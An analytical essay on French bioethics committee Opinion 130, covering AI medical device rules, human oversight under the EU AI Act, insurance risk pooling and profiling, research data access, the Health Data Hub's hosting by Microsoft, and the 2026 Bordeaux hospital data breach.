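Article 17 of the bioethics law of 2 August 2021 added rules to the public health code on medical devices whose algorithms have learned from big data. A professional who uses such a device for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. Professionals must also know when such processing takes place and have access to the patient data used and the results. Designers must ensure that users can understand how the algorithm works.

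Article 17 does not contain the phrase "human guarantee", although commentators often credit it with writing that guarantee into law. Parliament required information and explainability, but did not create an independent authority to check the system. The influence of Opinion 129, which called for a duty to inform patients, is better documented. Article 17 shares its subject and the term *données massives* with Opinion 130, but this resemblance does not show that the opinion influenced it.

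Opinion 130 has a much firmer link to the joint opinion on AI in medical diagnosis that the CCNE and CNPEN published in January 2023, because there the CCNE was developing its own principle of human oversight. The two committees again treated AI as an aid under human control, and they wanted evidence that it benefits patients.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates the two duties more clearly than Opinion 130 did. For high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, Articles 10 and 15 cover training data and accuracy, while Article 14 covers human oversight. Manufacturers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its results, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though the Pakistani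 trial suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, strongly resembles Opinion 130's human guarantee, but it has a more direct source in the work of the European Commission's expert group on AI. That group listed human oversight among its requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, seven weeks before Opinion 130 came out. The Act's duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Under either timetable, patients could not yet rely on Article 14 in December 2026.

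### The 2026 guide and Opinion 153

French hospitals and practices have more immediate guidance from HAS and the CNIL. The two authorities consulted on a draft from 5 March to 16 April 2026, as announced by AP-HP (2026), the Paris public hospital group. They adopted the final text on 18 November, according to Frapin (2026) in *IA en santé*, and published it on 27 November.

Teston (2026), in *IA en santé*, describes a guide whose eleven sheets cover topics from internal governance to how an organisation stops using a system. The guide applies to AI used in care, whether or not it counts as a medical device, and creates no new obligations. It does not require specific consent for every use of AI, but recommends that professionals obtain the patient's agreement before recording a consultation.

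Loupia (2026) reports in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux* that the guide requires self-employed doctors to check that a tool has its CE mark, learn to use it and validate every decision made with its help.

Users are also largely responsible for checking the system. The draft had separate sheets on whether a tool suits local conditions and on monitoring its performance, through which a hospital might discover a problem like group B's. A practice with two doctors has too few patients to test a tool. Teston notes that organisations with limited means can turn to scientific publications, other users' experience or partnerships with hospitals and research teams. These options are realistic, but they fall far short of the independent authorities in Recommendation 4.

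The CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins*, which presents the draft guide, insists that AI must serve people and meet the real needs of patients and professionals. The CCNE would agree, but the guide's introduction bases its advice on the AI Act and the GDPR, not on Opinion 130, so the opinion's influence, if any, is indirect.

In December 2026, the CCNE published Opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations, after a new Bioethics Forum with 330 events and about 20,000 participants. The opinion is meant as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. The announcement, the CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026*, includes AI among the themes but does not mention the human guarantee or Opinion 130. It lists digital tools and AI with climate, food and financial constraints as influences on health whose risks France should assess and try to prevent. In 2019, the committee had mostly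 discussed algorithms as tools that professionals use and must check, but many people now consult a chatbot before they see a doctor.

In an early hostile reaction, Gènéthique's *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026) included the criticism that the committee's thinking was unfinished and its recommendations were inconsistent with its long-term mission. The site filed the article under embryos, prenatal diagnosis and assisted reproduction, not AI. Those subjects seem likely to take up much of the debate on the next law, as they did in 2018.

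## Solidarity, data sharing and control of the platforms

### How prediction undermines risk pooling

Algorithms that predict illness can improve treatment, but they can also change who pays for it. French health insurance pools risk, so insured people share the cost of illness whatever their own chance of falling ill. The compulsory public scheme does most of this pooling. When the CCNE wrote Opinion 130, private supplementary insurance paid for a little under 14% of care, but a much larger share of glasses and dental work.

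Risk pooling depends partly on nobody knowing who will fall ill. In an invented group of 1,000 insured people, ten will each need treatment costing €50,000 this year. If nobody can tell who the ten are, everyone pays €500. But an insurer that profiles the group might identify 100 people who account for eight of the ten cases.

| | People | Cases | Total cost | Price per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
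| One pool | 1,000 | 10 | €500,000 | €500 |
| Flagged as high risk | 100 | 8 | €400,000 | €4,000 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 2 | €100,000 | about €111 |

Profiling moves most of the cost onto the 100 people flagged, 92 of whom won't need the treatment this year, and leaves the total bill unchanged. With perfect prediction, the ten people who need the treatment would each face a price of €50,000 and would effectively have no insurance.

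An insurer that dislikes pricing by individual risk can't easily avoid it. If a rival offers the other 900 people a price of €150, they have good reason to switch. The insurer that charges everyone the same is then left with the remaining 100 and has to charge them €4,000. This is probably the best argument for the committee's claim that "only the law can set limits on the individualization of risks". The committee also wanted the European Union to take the same approach.

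French public insurers may not select people by risk. The committee thought private insurers could get round such a ban by profiling people from records of their daily behaviour, without a medical questionnaire or any health data. In the public scheme, it was more worried that people would be forced to accept a treatment for the sake of efficiency. It gave the example of sleep apnoea, where home care already depended on remote monitoring showing that patients were following their treatment.

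Recommendation 8 is much weaker than this reasoning. It asks everyone involved in health to be "particularly vigilant" about equality, fairness and solidarity, but doesn't call for a law. Vigilance would not help the insurer in the example, which loses its customers however good its intentions are.

### Rewards for healthy behaviour

In 2014, the insurer Axa and the start-up Withings gave customers a connected bracelet and offered gift vouchers to those who walked 7,000 steps a day. The CCNE cited the offer as a sign that insurers were already adjusting premiums to behaviour. This slightly overstates the case, since a voucher is not a premium adjustment and a small perk leaves the risk pool more or less intact. But an insurer can learn from such a scheme which customers walk, and could later use the same data to set prices.

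Insurers can answer that rewards encourage prevention. Successful prevention, unlike profiling, lowers the total bill. In the invented example, if more walking cut the number of cases from ten to nine, the bill would fall to €450,000 and everyone in a single pool would pay €450, including people who never walk.

The committee replied that risk also depends on heredity, bad luck and social conditions, which people do not control. Rewards for steps are easiest to earn for people who are already fit, and someone with a bad hip gets nothing. The committee accepted campaigns encouraging the whole population to live more healthily. It objected to monitoring people selected for their risk and rewarding or punishing them for their results, which it considered intrusive and likely to stigmatise those who fall short. This is a good argument against tying prices to results, but a weaker one against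 a cheap voucher. The committee did not discuss whether such rewards get people walking.

If systematic monitoring became normal, people could also lose the freedom not to know about a risk, even when no treatment exists. The committee admitted that this was still hypothetical in 2019 because the necessary infrastructure was not yet working.

Schemes like Axa's also exclude people who do not use digital devices. The committee cited surveys from 2016 and 2017 in which 15% of the population, and 43% of people without diplomas, did not use the internet, and 10% of those aged 12 or over had no computer, smartphone or tablet. Many of these people are also among those who most need regular support. Recommendation 9 sets the goal that they should not lose out in care, but offers no method. A hospital could partly meet this goal by keeping a telephone line and paper forms, though the recommendation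 requires neither.

### Whether sharing data is a form of solidarity

Some people think data could strengthen solidarity. François Ewald, a French philosopher who writes on insurance, argued in 2013 that data gain value when people share them and so could support a new kind of mutuality. He also argued that regulators should not restrict this pooling.

Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc (2017), in *Big data ou l’illusion d’une synthèse par agrégation*, reject this idea. In social insurance, people share money to help the sick, whereas in what they call "solidarity by data", people share information and each gets a better forecast of their own risks. Anyone who can see that forecast becomes responsible for acting on it, and inequalities start to look like mere differences that individuals can change if they wish.

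They also deny that sharing data creates any social bond, because a database can compare people only after removing the relationships and circumstances they live in. Analysts can link obesity to diet, income and a lack of green space, but they will still miss the attitudes that make obesity acceptable in some people and intolerable in others.

The article appeared two years before Opinion 130 and does not oppose data sharing itself. The committee still has a good reply to it, because the committee wanted to protect risk pooling and never proposed replacing shared costs with shared data. It valued data for what they add to research and care. It also noted that profiling can identify the causes of inequality more precisely, which helps anyone trying to remedy them.

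The committee asked in its conclusion whether big data could create "another form of relation and solidarity", and Coutellec and Weil-Dubuc would say no. Their warning is most useful against an insurer that advertises data sharing as solidarity while pooling less and less of the cost.

### The cost of not sharing

The committee was just as worried that researchers would make too little use of data. Drug safety is one reason for this concern, because clinical trials usually enrol a small, carefully selected group and can miss harms that appear once a drug is in wide use. Suppose a drug has a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have about a 74% chance of including no case. Among a million users there would be about 100 cases, but researchers could find them only by linking prescriptions to later illness.

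The committee thought France was poorly organised for such work, with scattered data warehouses, registries and patient cohorts, and information systems that did not work together. It also thought France was well behind in genomics, but its comparison is hard to follow because it set a French capacity of 20,000 exomes and 10,000 genomes a year against countries able to do "tens of thousands" of analyses.

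Anonymising everything would not resolve the conflict between research and privacy. It means deleting or scrambling details that researchers need.

### Controlled access and the duties of researchers

The committee's preferred compromise was controlled access. A researcher applies to use a database for a particular project, and a committee checks four things:

- the project is relevant
- it fits what the participants agreed to
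- it follows the ethical and security rules
- the researcher undertakes to make the results public

Declared access is a lighter system in which researchers only have to identify themselves and accept the terms of use. The CCNE judged controlled access "the surest" model. It is slower, because someone has to read every application, and it governs only the people who apply, not whoever runs the servers. The committee noted that a company such as Amazon might host a genomic database.

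Recommendation 11 adds duties to evaluate the relevance of research openly, tell participants how it is progressing, and keep the data secure, traceable and safe from malicious use. When private companies take part, the committee also wants checks that they keep their promises not to disclose the data or use them for anything else.

France has a procedure for the first duty, in which an ethical and scientific committee, the CESREES, reviews projects that need the CNIL's authorisation. The duty to inform participants is harder to fulfil. The Health Data Hub (Plateforme des données de santé) has a useful public directory of projects, *Tous les projets Health Data Hub*, but people rarely look up a study they don't know they are in. The CCNE had wanted participants to receive regular news in plain language.

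Recommendation 12 extends research access to data from the internet and social media. Patients on sites such as PatientsLikeMe in the United States or Carenity in France describe side effects and daily life that hospital files may leave out. Researchers had used the language of Facebook posts to predict depression. CERNA, the digital ethics commission, had proposed requiring the big internet companies to open their data to science under strict conditions. The committee supported access with consent, for projects with strictly defined purposes and through platforms under controlled governance.

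Those limits are sensible, though strictly defined purposes are hard to reconcile with the committee's own point that big data research often starts without a hypothesis. There is also a risk that an insurer could use a method developed to detect depression in a study. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given vetted researchers a way to access data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create, but not for medical research in general.

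### Sovereignty and the choice of Microsoft

The committee used "sovereignty" to mean the ability of France and Europe to store, process and govern health data at home. It thought France lacked the technology to keep up. Medical imaging data alone were growing by 20% to 40% a year, and large American companies were ready to host them. In November 2018, Microsoft had obtained French certification for its four data centres in the country. The committee's argument was partly about trust, because an institution that promises patients controlled access must have enough control over the data to keep its promise.

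Recommendation 10 calls for shared, interconnected national platforms, open to public and private users. The committee described the Health Data Hub as "a first response", but it was endorsing an existing plan. A report on artificial intelligence by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani had recommended the platform in March 2018. The bill that included it had passed its first reading in the National Assembly on 26 March 2019, two months before the opinion came out.

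Fallery (2021) writes in *La plateforme de données de santé Health data hub* that the Hub's planners chose Microsoft as its host in late 2018, without a public tender. If he is right, they had chosen a foreign company several months before the committee recommended the Hub as a defence against dependence on such companies.

Under the US Cloud Act, an American judge can demand personal data that an American company manages anywhere in the world. Even a Microsoft data centre near Paris therefore does not give France the control that the committee had in mind.

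Stéphanie Combes, the Hub's director, defended the choice, saying they had preferred to move fast so that France would not fall behind. Opinion 130 gives her some support, since the committee had said that failing to use beneficial technology was unethical. The committee wanted both speed and sovereignty but did not say which should come first if the quickest host was American.

### The courts, the CNIL and a slow departure

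In June 2020, a group of claimants asked the Conseil d'État to suspend the Hub. They included doctors' unions, free-software companies, Fallery himself and Didier Sicard, a former president of the CCNE. Fallery's account of that year is therefore a claimant's. The court did not suspend the platform, but on 19 June it gave the Hub fifteen days to send the CNIL details of its pseudonymisation.

In July, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, the agreement covering transfers of personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. The claimants went back to court. In October, the CNIL called for an end to storing the data with Microsoft. The Conseil d'État then recognised a risk that the US government could obtain the data, but found no serious and imminent threat that would justify stopping the platform at once. It asked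 for more guarantees. In November, the health minister promised to leave Microsoft within two years.

The Hub missed that deadline. In December 2023, the CNIL authorised it to run a new research warehouse on Microsoft's cloud for three years, while regretting that no European provider could meet its needs in time. The Conseil d'État rejected challenges to that decision in 2024. A law passed in May 2024 required protection against access by non-European authorities, but allowed temporary exemptions.

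France got the national platform that Recommendation 10 called for, but for more than six years the platform lacked the independence that was supposed to come with it. It was still on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in early February 2026, when three ministers had to decide whether to move it in a single step. *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) uses the decision as a case study in the gap between what the law demands and what a government carries out. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the move is complete.

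### Who should govern the data

Fallery criticises more than the choice of host. He does not want to leave ethics to codes of conduct that AI practitioners write themselves, and he is sceptical of official "trusted third parties" that certify good behaviour. He cites Opinion 130 as an example of the second approach, quoting its demand that people be told how the supervisory authority acts as a trusted third party. He discusses the opinion only in that passage.

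He prefers that the people affected make the rules together, as the communities behind internet standards and free software have done. He would let the Hub regulate access but leave the production and hosting of data to other, decentralised bodies.

The best reply is that health data need somebody with the authority to refuse access. Programmers who dislike the rules of a free-software project can copy the code and start another, but patients can't take back records that someone else has copied. Self-government also favours people with time and technical skill, and those without digital access would struggle to take part. Separating the regulator from the hosts is a better idea, and it fits Recommendation 10, which calls for several linked platforms and doesn't require one central store.

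France has moved some way in that direction. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, examined hospitals' own data warehouses, in which public authorities had invested €75 million. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé*, the court confirmed that the Hub will no longer be the single entry point to the university hospitals' warehouses.

However, decentralisation has not solved the sovereignty problem. Boero (2026), in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux*, reports that the auditors recognised progress in November 2026 but regretted that sovereignty was still incomplete. Hosting for these warehouses does not always have to meet the highest standard.

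### The Bordeaux breach

Local control does not guarantee security either. On 23 November 2026, Bordeaux University Hospital detected an intrusion into its computer systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Cyberattaque au CHU de Bordeaux* (2026) reported initial findings that the intruders had taken nearly 30 gigabytes of data, some of it from the electronic patient record. On 4 December, the hospital confirmed that the leak affected nearly four million people (Chauvin, *Cyberattaque géante du meilleur hôpital public de France*, 2026).

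Sereni (2026) reports in *Francia, hackerato ospedale a Bordeaux. Trafugati dati personali a milioni di pazienti* that patients' personal and medical data had by then appeared on the dark web. The specialist site FrenchBreaches, not the hospital, put the theft at a terabyte, including diagnoses, prescriptions and test results dating back to 1989.

The hospital had first attributed only about 2 gigabytes to patient files. That is about 500 bytes for each of the four million people, enough for a name, a date of birth and a line or two about an illness.

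In Recommendation 11, the CCNE calls for both security and traceability. The intruders got past the hospital's security, and the gap between the two figures for the stolen data, 30 gigabytes and a terabyte, suggests that it was also difficult to trace what they took. But the attack was on a hospital, not the Health Data Hub, so it provides little evidence about how well controlled access works for research.

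Refusing to share data with researchers would not have protected the patients affected by the Bordeaux breach, because a hospital needs their records to treat them. But every extra copy made for research gives attackers another target. The committee noted in 2019 that researchers could already query databases at several sites without moving the data, and the breach is a good reason to prefer that method where it works.
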